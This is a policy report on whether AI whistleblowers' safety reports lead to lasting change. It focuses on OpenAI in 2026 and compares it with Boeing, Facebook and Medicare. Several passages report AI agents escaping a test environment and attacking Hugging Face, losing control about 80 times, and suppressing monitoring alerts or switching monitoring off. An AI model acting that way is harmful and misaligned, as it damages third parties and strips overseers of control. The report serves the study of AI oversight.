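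The Directive also protects, where relevant, organisations that the whistleblower works for. The testing firm might have a claim of its own if the developer dropped it because of her report, a form of punishment that is hard to challenge in California. The developer would have to show that it ended the contract for another reason.

Anonymity might not protect her for long. If only four people could see the logs, the developer could probably guess who sent them as soon as the Commission asked about those nine days. The Commission could ask the developer to switch the monitoring back on, but it would need a way to find out if the engineers turned it off again. Otherwise, the next tester with access to the logs might be the first outsider to notice.

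## What has followed when AI workers raised safety concerns?

AI developers have changed some practices after staff raised safety concerns. The best-documented cases are at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which in 2026 paused some training, held back a model and agreed to let outside researchers study its systems. By November 2026 these changes were at most a few months old, and most of the evidence for them came from OpenAI. Very few of the known concerns went to a regulator, so the cases show little about what a regulator could achieve with a report.

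### Where the concerns went

| First recipient | Known cases |
|---|---|
| Managers | Two OpenAI employees' emails about weak monitoring of models during tests (2026) |
| Outside safety groups | Three OpenAI researchers' contacts with such groups, which the company treated as misconduct (2026) |
| The public | An open letter asking for a right to warn (2024); statements by David Robinson and Jacob Coxon on leaving their jobs (2026) |
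| Legislators | No documented first report, though members of Congress took up cases that had already become public (2024 and 2026) |
| Regulators | A complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts (2024); a petition to two attorneys general about its ownership (2025) |

Neither approach to a regulator was about how OpenAI tested a particular model. There is therefore no well-documented case in which an AI worker reported an unsafe practice to a regulator and outsiders could check whether it stopped. Confidential reports may exist, but California will not publish its first summary of reports under SB 53 until 2027 at the earliest.

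Most of the known cases also come from one company, OpenAI. It may have worse problems than its rivals, or its staff may be more willing to talk to journalists.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 former OpenAI staff objected to the agreements the company gave people when they left. These included a non-disclosure term, which stops someone from revealing company information, and a non-disparagement term, which stops them from criticising the company even if they reveal nothing secret. Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, so an engineer with $1 million in shares could have had to give them up to say publicly that the company rushed its safety tests.

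In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for better whistleblower protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Hill's *Senators press OpenAI over safety concerns after whistleblower complaint* reports that by July a group of whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI had blocked staff from warning regulators about the risks of its technology.

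The complaint about OpenAI's contracts suited the SEC's powers, because the agency's rules forbid anyone to impede people who want to contact it. The SEC could have judged the wording of the contracts without deciding whether any model was dangerous. But because the complaint was about contracts, a complete victory for the whistleblowers would have made later reports easier without changing how OpenAI tested its models.

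Legislators responded within weeks. On 22 July, the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company was meeting its public safety commitments. Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August, citing press reports in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety procedures to launch the GPT-4o model. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections, according to CapEdge. Whistleblower Network News reports that Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the agreements.

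OpenAI dropped the threat to equity once it became public, and said it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Anyone leaving the company can verify this change by reading the contract, but it is harder to tell whether staff now feel free to speak. The lawmakers wrote too soon after the complaint for their letters to show what the SEC did with it. OpenAI also kept its rules on sensitive information, and relied on those rules when it dismissed three researchers in 2026.

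### A petition about who controls OpenAI

In 2025, ten former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop the company from transferring control of its technology from a charity to a for-profit business, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. One of them, former policy and ethics adviser Page Hedley, worried about who would own and control the technology once OpenAI had created it.

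California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring later that year. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with several security commitments, including one to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a report by Politico).

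The former employees did not get what they had asked for, and it is unclear how much they contributed to the creation of the committee, because labour leaders and charities had also petitioned the attorneys general. The agreement is unusual among the changes at OpenAI because the company can't abandon it without answering to a public authority. But a committee that reviews models is a change of policy, and it was supposed to be in place by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI lost control of its models during a test.

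### Two employees warn about monitoring

Months before that, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next published its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

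In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The emails are good evidence that the employees gave a warning and that executives put speed first. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker, because it comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously. The newspaper also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but his reply in the article doesn't address the emails.

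Better monitoring might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI was also slow to act on what it had already detected. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI's own report acknowledges that an internal team had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company had more than a month to act on this, and it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The models in the cyber tests also lacked the systems that normally review and block risky activity, so the employees' general worry seems to have been justified, whether or not they had these particular tests in mind.

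OpenAI responded very differently to a later warning. DT Next reports that in late September the company announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. This is the clearest known case of an AI developer acting on an internal concern to its own detriment. But by then OpenAI had suffered a public scandal and several authorities were asking questions, and the decision applied to only one model. It doesn't show that executives would delay the next launch if staff raised similar concerns when the company was under less scrutiny.

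OpenAI's new monitors are the change that most directly answers the two employees. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 29 October that these monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the attack. But engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what that attack looked like, and the next one may look different. Early in October, OpenAI had also disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta cites this finding in a lawsuit described in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

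A replay of one attack can't show how many false alarms a monitor raises either. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor flags 95 of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,094 alerts, and only one in 12 would point to a dangerous test. If launch dates are tight, staff may start to dismiss alerts, and OpenAI would then repeat its problem from May, when people saw the signals but did not respond fast enough.

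Outsiders who report technical flaws have an advantage over employees who report poor oversight, because they can repeat the attack to see whether the company has fixed the flaw. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, told OpenAI about a bug that could expose a user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report made no progress in the official programme until Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of information security. OpenAI then fixed the bug, which Wardle confirmed. An employee who reports that the company monitors its tests too loosely has no such simple way to check for improvement, and no way at all after leaving.

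### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records of the attack.

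In its first statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 9 October, the company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. They also denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they had supported the three researchers' work and admired their willingness to challenge ideas (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR report, carried by KJZZ).

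The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She once needed access to the inbox for work, could not get the IT department to remove it, and told an executive when she clicked on a sensitive email by accident |
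| Balesni | He was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | Nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or put the reason in writing |

Safety researchers fired by OpenAI wrote in a joint letter that they had dealt with outside groups as part of their jobs and in discussion with board members and top executives. They also denied being the source for a news article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

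The dispute depends on messages that outsiders have not seen. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. Someone leaking secrets might use that setting, but someone might also use it for every conversation. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether the researchers leaked anything.

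OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for withholding the details, since it could not easily prove a leak in public without repeating the secret. But the researchers can't answer an unspecified accusation. An independent investigator could test OpenAI's explanation by asking how it treated other employees who opened the wrong email or used disappearing messages. If it merely warned those who had no contact with safety groups, its explanation would look like a pretext. If it dismissed them too, the researchers' account would be much weaker.

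*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of whistleblowers, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with an outside auditor. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but the investigation had probably started before the signing, because it was thorough enough to include examining three people's phones.

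It is also unclear whether any whistleblower law applied. SB 53 does not cover reports to outside groups such as METR and Redwood. If Korbak is right that speaking to METR was his job, a court might not regard what he told it as a disclosure, and he could lose protection.

Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, they could affect what OpenAI's remaining staff report. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang warned staff on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". OpenAI's leaders say that critical debate about safety happens there every day. Both sides have an interest in what they say, so confidential interviews by an outsider, like those the NRC held with 75 people at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, would be much better evidence.

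### Letters from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI in August about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied on 31 August and, according to a later letter from his office, referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the research by METR and Redwood. Casar judged the reply inadequate and asked again in September.

On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats also wrote about the dismissals. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They complained that OpenAI's August reply had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring, which the New York Times had since revealed.

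The lawmakers asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked him to promise that the pause OpenAI had announced in September, covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, would continue until there was independent oversight. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Individual members of Congress can't compel one, so such letters work mainly through publicity.

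### Warnings after resignation

Other insiders have taken their concerns to the public. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw safety reports for 12 major model launches. After resigning, he argued in the Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that the company's culture was broken and that AI needed safeguards more like those in aviation or nuclear power, according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

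Robinson knew the safety process as well as almost anyone, so his criticism deserves weight. But he was criticising a culture, and no inspector could visit six months later to check whether OpenAI had corrected it. The company's reply was partly true. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused that decision.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, in September 2026. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision and that his warnings about where the technology was heading caught lawmakers' attention. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, so his resignation was a response more to the industry than to a particular practice at Anthropic.

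Anthropic and OpenAI promised that month to give outside evaluators more access. Coxon's departure may have added to the pressure, but so did the attack itself and a July open letter in which more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies asked for slower development. No one can say how much each contributed. Public statements seem to have helped make safety a political issue, which may matter more in the end than correcting one fault, but their effect on any one practice is very hard to trace.

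### Contracted workers who label data

AI developers also depend on contractors' staff, who label training data and sort through violent or sexual material so that models learn to avoid it. In Kenya, data labellers and content moderators have complained to the courts and to parliament that this work harmed them. They were reporting a danger to themselves, so success would mean less exposure to disturbing material, decent pay and psychological care that continues after the job ends.

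A client can make a complaint about harmful work disappear without reducing the harm. Suppose a contractor's staff each read 200 descriptions of violence a day, and the developer cancels the contract after a scandal. The contractor's staff then read none, but if the developer sends the same texts to a company in another country, someone else reads them there, perhaps for less money. Closing a detention centre can displace harm in the same way. To detect this, an investigator would have to follow the work from one contractor to the next, and only the client knows where it all goes. A court order against the contractor alone would leave the most important decisions, on the price and the amount of material, with the client.

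### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's charitable and commercial arms. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). No court has yet ruled on either claim.

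The state wants an injunction, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained unfairly, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, may be the least important part. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents on roughly 80 occasions. If a court counted each occasion as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state could argue for a much higher count, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation.

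Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* explains that an injunction could force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The two employees had asked for better monitoring months before the attack. Bonta is using older, more general laws, which may allow him to obtain a remedy that SB 53 left out.

Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. His point about other companies has some basis, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests. But a common fault can still be unlawful, and OpenAI has had the most known incidents.

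OpenAI and Bonta also disagree about how much the company has told the state. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. If Bonta is right, even an authority that can legally demand documents has struggled to learn what happened inside the company. An insider who knows which documents exist would then be very useful to him.

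There is no clear sign that an insider prompted the case. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the figure of more than 80 losses of control to OpenAI's own admission. It also quotes "current and former employees" on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. But the quoted words match a public statement that Paul Christiano made when he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, reproduced in AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of 'catastrophic' loss of control*, so they are not evidence of a confidential tip.

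Bonta had also announced his investigation by early September, weeks before the newspaper report on the two employees' emails. Insiders could have contacted him privately, and the state would have good reason not to reveal it. His office is now asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, so staff may still influence the case even if they did not start it.

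In an earlier lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users, Florida's attorney general relies more openly on insiders' warnings, accusing OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). An ignored warning can help a state prove that a company knew about a danger, but by then it is too late for the employee's warning to prevent the harm.

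### What changed, and who checked it

| Concern | What followed | Main evidence for the change | Time in place by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | OpenAI said it had removed non-disparagement terms | OpenAI's statements | About two years, if it has kept its word |
| Petition on ownership | A committee to review models' safety, though the petition may not have caused it | A binding agreement with California | About a year |
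| Emails about monitoring | By the workers' account, nothing at first; new monitors after the attack | OpenAI's replay of the attack | Weeks |
| Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held the model back | OpenAI's announcement | Under two months |
| Dismissed researchers' letter | OpenAI agreed with their recommendations and went ahead with outside access it had already promised | OpenAI's announcement, naming the outside groups | Days |
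| Robinson's and Coxon's warnings | No change that anyone can trace to them | – | – |

Giving outside researchers access could eventually supply the independent evidence that most of these changes lack. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their researchers will have access to experimental models, intermediate versions, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo will look for signs that models hide bad behaviour or get around safeguards. The others will study how OpenAI trains its models and how well its existing checks work.

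Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. METR's place in the pilot suggests this hasn't happened. Altman had promised such access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the researchers' letter probably did no more than help hold OpenAI to its promise.

The pilot's limits make it harder to verify a change. Apollo can study only the models and training periods it has agreed with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. A company that knows which training run outsiders will examine can take more care with that run, much as Carnival prepared its ships before audits. The pilot is also voluntary, so OpenAI could end it when public attention moves on.

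Outside researchers would learn more if staff could tell them where to look. For example, an engineer who knows that a team switched off its monitors could save an evaluator weeks of searching. But three people who worked with outside groups have just lost their jobs, and they and OpenAI still disagree about what the rules allowed. Until OpenAI puts in writing what employees may tell evaluators, cautious engineers have good reason to keep quiet.

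## Which findings carry over to AI developers?

No one has yet traced a report about an unsafe practice at an AI developer from the regulator who received it through to a lasting correction, so predictions must rely on evidence from other industries. A finding carries over if the mechanism behind it is also present at an AI developer. Leder-Luis could measure how much money whistleblowers saved Medicare because Medicare had a record of every bill it paid. No one receives a comparable record of harm from AI developers, so we can't use his estimate to predict what a report about AI would achieve. But dismissing a whistleblower can frighten the remaining staff in any workplace where they hear about it, including an AI laboratory.

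### Six conditions compared

The cases so far suggest six conditions that help change to last.

| Condition | Contracted detention centre | Medicare provider | Frontier developer | Is lasting change more or less likely at the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear rule | Written standards, but vague ones on force | Detailed billing rules | Few rules, some of which the developer writes | Less |
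| A measurable harm | Beatings leave few records | Medicare holds every bill | Logs record practices, but the worst harms are rare or have never happened | More for logged practices, less for the rest |
| An inspector with access | Can enter, often on an announced visit | Can check bills and medical records | Often needs the developer's consent | Less, for now |
| A sanction the firm feels | Mostly small deductions | Triple damages, or exclusion from Medicare | Small fines in California, larger ones in the EU | Less in California, unclear in the EU |
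| A payer able to withdraw | One public body, often short of alternatives | One very large public payer | Many customers and investors | Less |
| Staff who can find other work | Few options for low-paid local staff | Some options, and a possible reward | Many options, but equity at stake and few employers | Unclear |

The lack of clear rules is partly a scientific problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out that AI has no rigorous science of evaluation. If a law requires a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, experts can disagree about whether two days of testing were enough, whereas anyone can check whether a hospital billed for an overnight stay. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) warn that staff may also struggle to judge whether a system is high-risk before anyone has used it. They suggest that an AI whistleblower office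 advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Counting rare disasters is a poor way to measure reform. Suppose a developer's careless testing carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, and a reform would cut this to 0.1 percent. The chance of five years without a disaster would be 95 percent without the reform and 99.5 percent with it. After five such years, a regulator would still have almost no idea whether the developer had reformed. It would have to check the developer's testing practices instead, such as whether monitoring ran during every test. A developer's software can record this minute by minute, but no detention centre has such a complete record of how its officers treat people.

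Outsiders have poor access to those records at present, and a developer that controls what they see can resume a practice unnoticed. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. But a government could improve access sooner than most of the other conditions, because doing so requires a law or a court order rather than better science.

No customer has the power over a frontier developer that Medicare has over a hospital. If a public agency cancelled its contract, the developer would still have its other customers. Many of the people a dangerous model might harm are not customers, so they have no business to withdraw. To have similar leverage, a regulator would need the power to delay or restrict the product itself.

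AI staff appear to be in a much stronger position than care assistants or detention officers. Beri and Baker cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They take this as a sign of how much an AI whistleblower might sacrifice, but it also suggests that rivals compete hard for the same people. If so, losing one job should be less frightening, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained more when losing a job cost them less.

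Equity can reverse this advantage. An engineer with $1 million in unvested shares might find a new job within a month but still lose as much as a care assistant on $35,000 a year earns in 28 years. The industry is also small and close-knit, as Beri and Baker note, so a reputation for disloyalty could follow her to every employer that does similar work. Good job prospects also make it easier to resign without reporting anything, and someone who has left can't see whether the practice returns. Contracted data labellers usually have neither the equity nor the job offers, so their position is closer to that of detention staff.

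### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wanted to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each, they used interviews and press reports to record up to 58 details about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

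Employers or others retaliated against 17 of the whistleblowers (57 percent). Another three may have suffered retaliation, but information is missing, so the rate could be as high as 67 percent. Both figures are higher than the 42 percent in Brown's survey of ordinary workplaces, as expected from a sample of famous cases. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

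We can't estimate a success rate from Beri and Baker's sample, because they could include only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect. For the same reason, we can't tell which methods work. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. These figures don't establish that external reports succeed where internal ones fail. If 83 percent of unsuccessful whistleblowers also ended up going outside, the choice made no difference. Researchers would need data on unsuccessful reports to find out, and those seldom become public.

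At least 67 percent of the cases involved organisations that had already had a whistleblower, and at least 53 percent involved organisations that had another one later. These figures don't show that most organisations relapse, because the later whistleblower may have reported something quite different, perhaps in another department or country.

The organisations were also very large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, including estimates. If every organisation produced one well-known whistleblower a year for every 200,000 employees, however well it behaved, one with 38,000 employees would have about an 85 percent chance of at least one in the next ten years. One with 5,000 employees would have about a 22 percent chance. Neither chance depends on a relapse. To establish a relapse, an investigator would have to show that the reported practice stopped and then started again. OpenAI has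 had several whistleblowers since 2024, but they raised different matters, including exit contracts, ownership and monitoring.

The study is more useful on what deters people from reporting. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40 percent of cases, nearly as common as fear of retaliation, at 43 percent or more. This agrees with Heese and Leonelli, so protection alone would not be enough for an AI whistleblower office. Beri and Baker deliberately don't cover how an office should process reports, except to recommend enough staff and money.

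### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

Boeing is the closest industrial comparison. Like a frontier AI developer, it makes a complicated product that it understands far better than any outsider, and it does many of the safety checks itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets an independent group inside Boeing act on the agency's behalf. This group can, for example, issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. AI developers also test their own models, but not under authority that a regulator has delegated to them and can withdraw.

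The FAA has taken this authority back twice. It stopped Boeing from certifying 737 MAX jets in 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, and 787 jets in 2022, because of production faults (FAA, 2026). Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* reports that in January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA had by then been issuing the final certificates for new MAX jets for more than four years, but its own check at the end of the production line did not prevent the accident.

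The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX jets a month. This was stricter than Carnival's probation, during which the ships kept sailing, but less strict than Millstone's complete shutdown. Boeing could keep earning money, but it had to satisfy inspectors before it could build more. In October 2025, after extensive reviews of the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42 (Yamat and Funk, 2025), allowing Boeing to build up to 48 more jets a year.

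The agency returned the power to issue certificates just as gradually. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA certified some of the jets in alternating weeks (FAA (2025)). Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable findings about production quality in both sets of weeks, so it let Boeing certify all 737 MAX and 787 jets again from 20 July 2026. This was a better test than a single inspection, because the factories stayed the same while the certifier changed. But Boeing knew that the FAA would compare the results, and the two sets of inspectors may have missed the same faults. By mid-November 2026, Boeing had regained its full powers less than four months earlier and the FAA was still auditing its production, so it was too early to judge whether the improvement would last.

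Boeing is much weaker evidence of what employees' reports achieve. Beri and Baker's sample includes the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, who filed a retaliation complaint. But the FAA attributes its certificate decisions to the two crashes and the production faults, and it limited production after the door-plug accident. It doesn't credit employees' reports with any of these decisions. Reports may have helped inspectors decide where to look, but as far as is known, the strongest restrictions came after people had died or part of an aircraft had come off in flight.

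An AI regulator could copy the FAA's method of returning powers in stages. It could let a developer approve some of its own safety tests while outside evaluators ran the others, then compare their findings. It could also place inspectors where models are developed. According to Airways, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, wants government staff deeper inside Boeing's factories instead of just "signing off at the end". An AI inspector who arrives the week before a launch would have the same disadvantage as an aviation inspector who sees only the finished aircraft. But AI inspectors couldn't check a model against an approved design, as aviation inspectors can with each jet, because no government has approved a design for a safe frontier model.

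### What regulators did after Frances Haugen's complaints

Facebook is the closest comparison in the technology industry. Frances Haugen, a former employee, filed eight complaints with the SEC (Just Security) and in 2021 made internal documents public. The company, now called Meta, faced claims that it knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image.

The SEC was poorly suited to deal with that harm because it could penalise Facebook for misleading investors, but not for making teenagers miserable. Kang (2021), in *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?*, explains that the agency would have had to prove that executives intended to hide or lie about problems. The false statement would also have to be important enough to influence an investor. Fox Business reports in *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach* that lawyers thought some of Haugen's claims might meet this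 standard, but not all of them were traditional securities fraud.

The SEC wouldn't say in 2021 whether it had opened an investigation into Haugen's complaints, and there is no sign that it brought a case over them. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a filing for the quarter to March 2026, describes government inquiries into a former employee's allegations, beginning in September 2021. It also describes private investor lawsuits over the same matters, but mentions no SEC charge. Before Haugen came forward, lawyers had been filing complaints with the SEC for anonymous Facebook whistleblowers since 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News.

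The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, also made little progress. Facebook had paid it a $5 billion penalty in 2020 over privacy and accepted a binding order. In May 2023 the FTC tried to tighten that order, partly to stop Meta from making money from minors' data. Meta challenged this in court, and in July 2025 the FTC suspended its proceeding until the courts decided. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lists the FTC's action among the regulatory responses to Haugen, but the original order resulted from an earlier scandal, so her influence on the 2023 action is uncertain.

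State attorneys general achieved the most. Their investigation followed newspaper reports, first in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, that Facebook knew about the harm to teenagers (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026). A coalition of states sued in 2023, and the trial began on 18 August 2026. Another insider, the former engineering director Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta had found far more harmful experiences among young users in its own studies than it admitted publicly (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The two sides settled on 26 August, and the judge entered the judgment that day, the Daily Journal reports. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

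Under the settlement, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 am, unless a parent lifts the restriction. It must also hide like counts from them and respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports about harmful content within six hours (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). An auditor will have access to Meta's systems, records and staff, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. Most of the duties last ten years (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026), but the auditor will check compliance for only five (Fortune, 2026). After that, the states may again depend on insiders to notice if Meta stops complying.

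The settlement money may matter less than the auditor. Meta will pay the states up to $18 billion over ten years, about 33 days of its 2025 revenue, and will owe some of that only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms. Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) noted that Facebook's profits had cushioned it against earlier fines. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta still earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it still gains when young people spend more time on its apps. Béjar welcomed the agreement but said that it "allows Meta to define harm". AI developers have similar freedom when they write their own safety frameworks.

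Haugen's disclosure probably contributed to the settlement, but not through her report to the SEC. Her documents went public, and prosecutors with more suitable laws took up the issue. States could also build a case without an insider. In New Mexico's separate suit, which ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta in March 2026, investigators posed as children online and recorded what happened (WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026)).

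Similar legal tools are available against AI developers. California used its Unfair Competition Law against Meta and has now used it against OpenAI. But the Meta case took almost five years from the first disclosures to a judgment, and the new limits are too recent to tell whether they work.

### Fast companies and slow investigations

A five-year investigation could be far too slow for AI. Bommasani and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 among the most capable models of March 2025. An investigation into either model that began that month and took as long as the Facebook case would end in early 2030. Developers had replaced both models by 2026, so a judgment on how one of them should have been tested might be of only historical interest.

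A company's habits can last much longer than its products, though. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing for which Beri and Baker had end dates, the median duration was three years. A developer that rushes its tests could do so for several models in a row, so an order to finish testing before launch would still be useful after the original model was retired. Courts can also update an order. The judges who oversee Meta's settlement can modify it, which may be necessary if the company redesigns its apps within the ten years. The speed of AI development is therefore a strong argument against remedies that apply to a single model, but a weaker one against duties that apply to how a company works.

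Supporters of AI regulation can also argue that there are few companies to watch. If 30 inspectors covered the more than 15,000 US nursing homes, each would be responsible for over 500, but the same 30 could cover six AI developers with five inspectors at each. Those inspectors could search detailed logs, while a care inspector often has to choose between two accounts of what happened in a resident's bedroom.

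Having few sites to inspect helps, but it doesn't guarantee good oversight. The FAA concentrated on one manufacturer and had inspectors in its factories, yet it did not prevent the door-plug accident. AI logs also help only if they are complete, and OpenAI has disclosed that its agents could switch monitoring off. An independent copy of the logs that neither the developer's staff nor its models could alter would be much better evidence. Without one, the small number of developers makes inspection cheaper but not necessarily more accurate.

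### What can be transferred

The findings on retaliation carry over best, because only a few people at a developer may be able to see that a practice has resumed. Carnival prepared its ships before audits, and a developer could realistically prepare for AI evaluations in the same way. Like Haugen, who reported to the SEC, AI workers may have to rely on an agency that deals only with fraud.

The estimates from Medicare do not carry over to AI developers, and neither does the threat that a single payer will end the contract. The 9 percent fall in injuries after safety inspections in California can't be used to predict the size of any effect either, because an AI regulator would be looking for failures that may not have hurt anyone yet.

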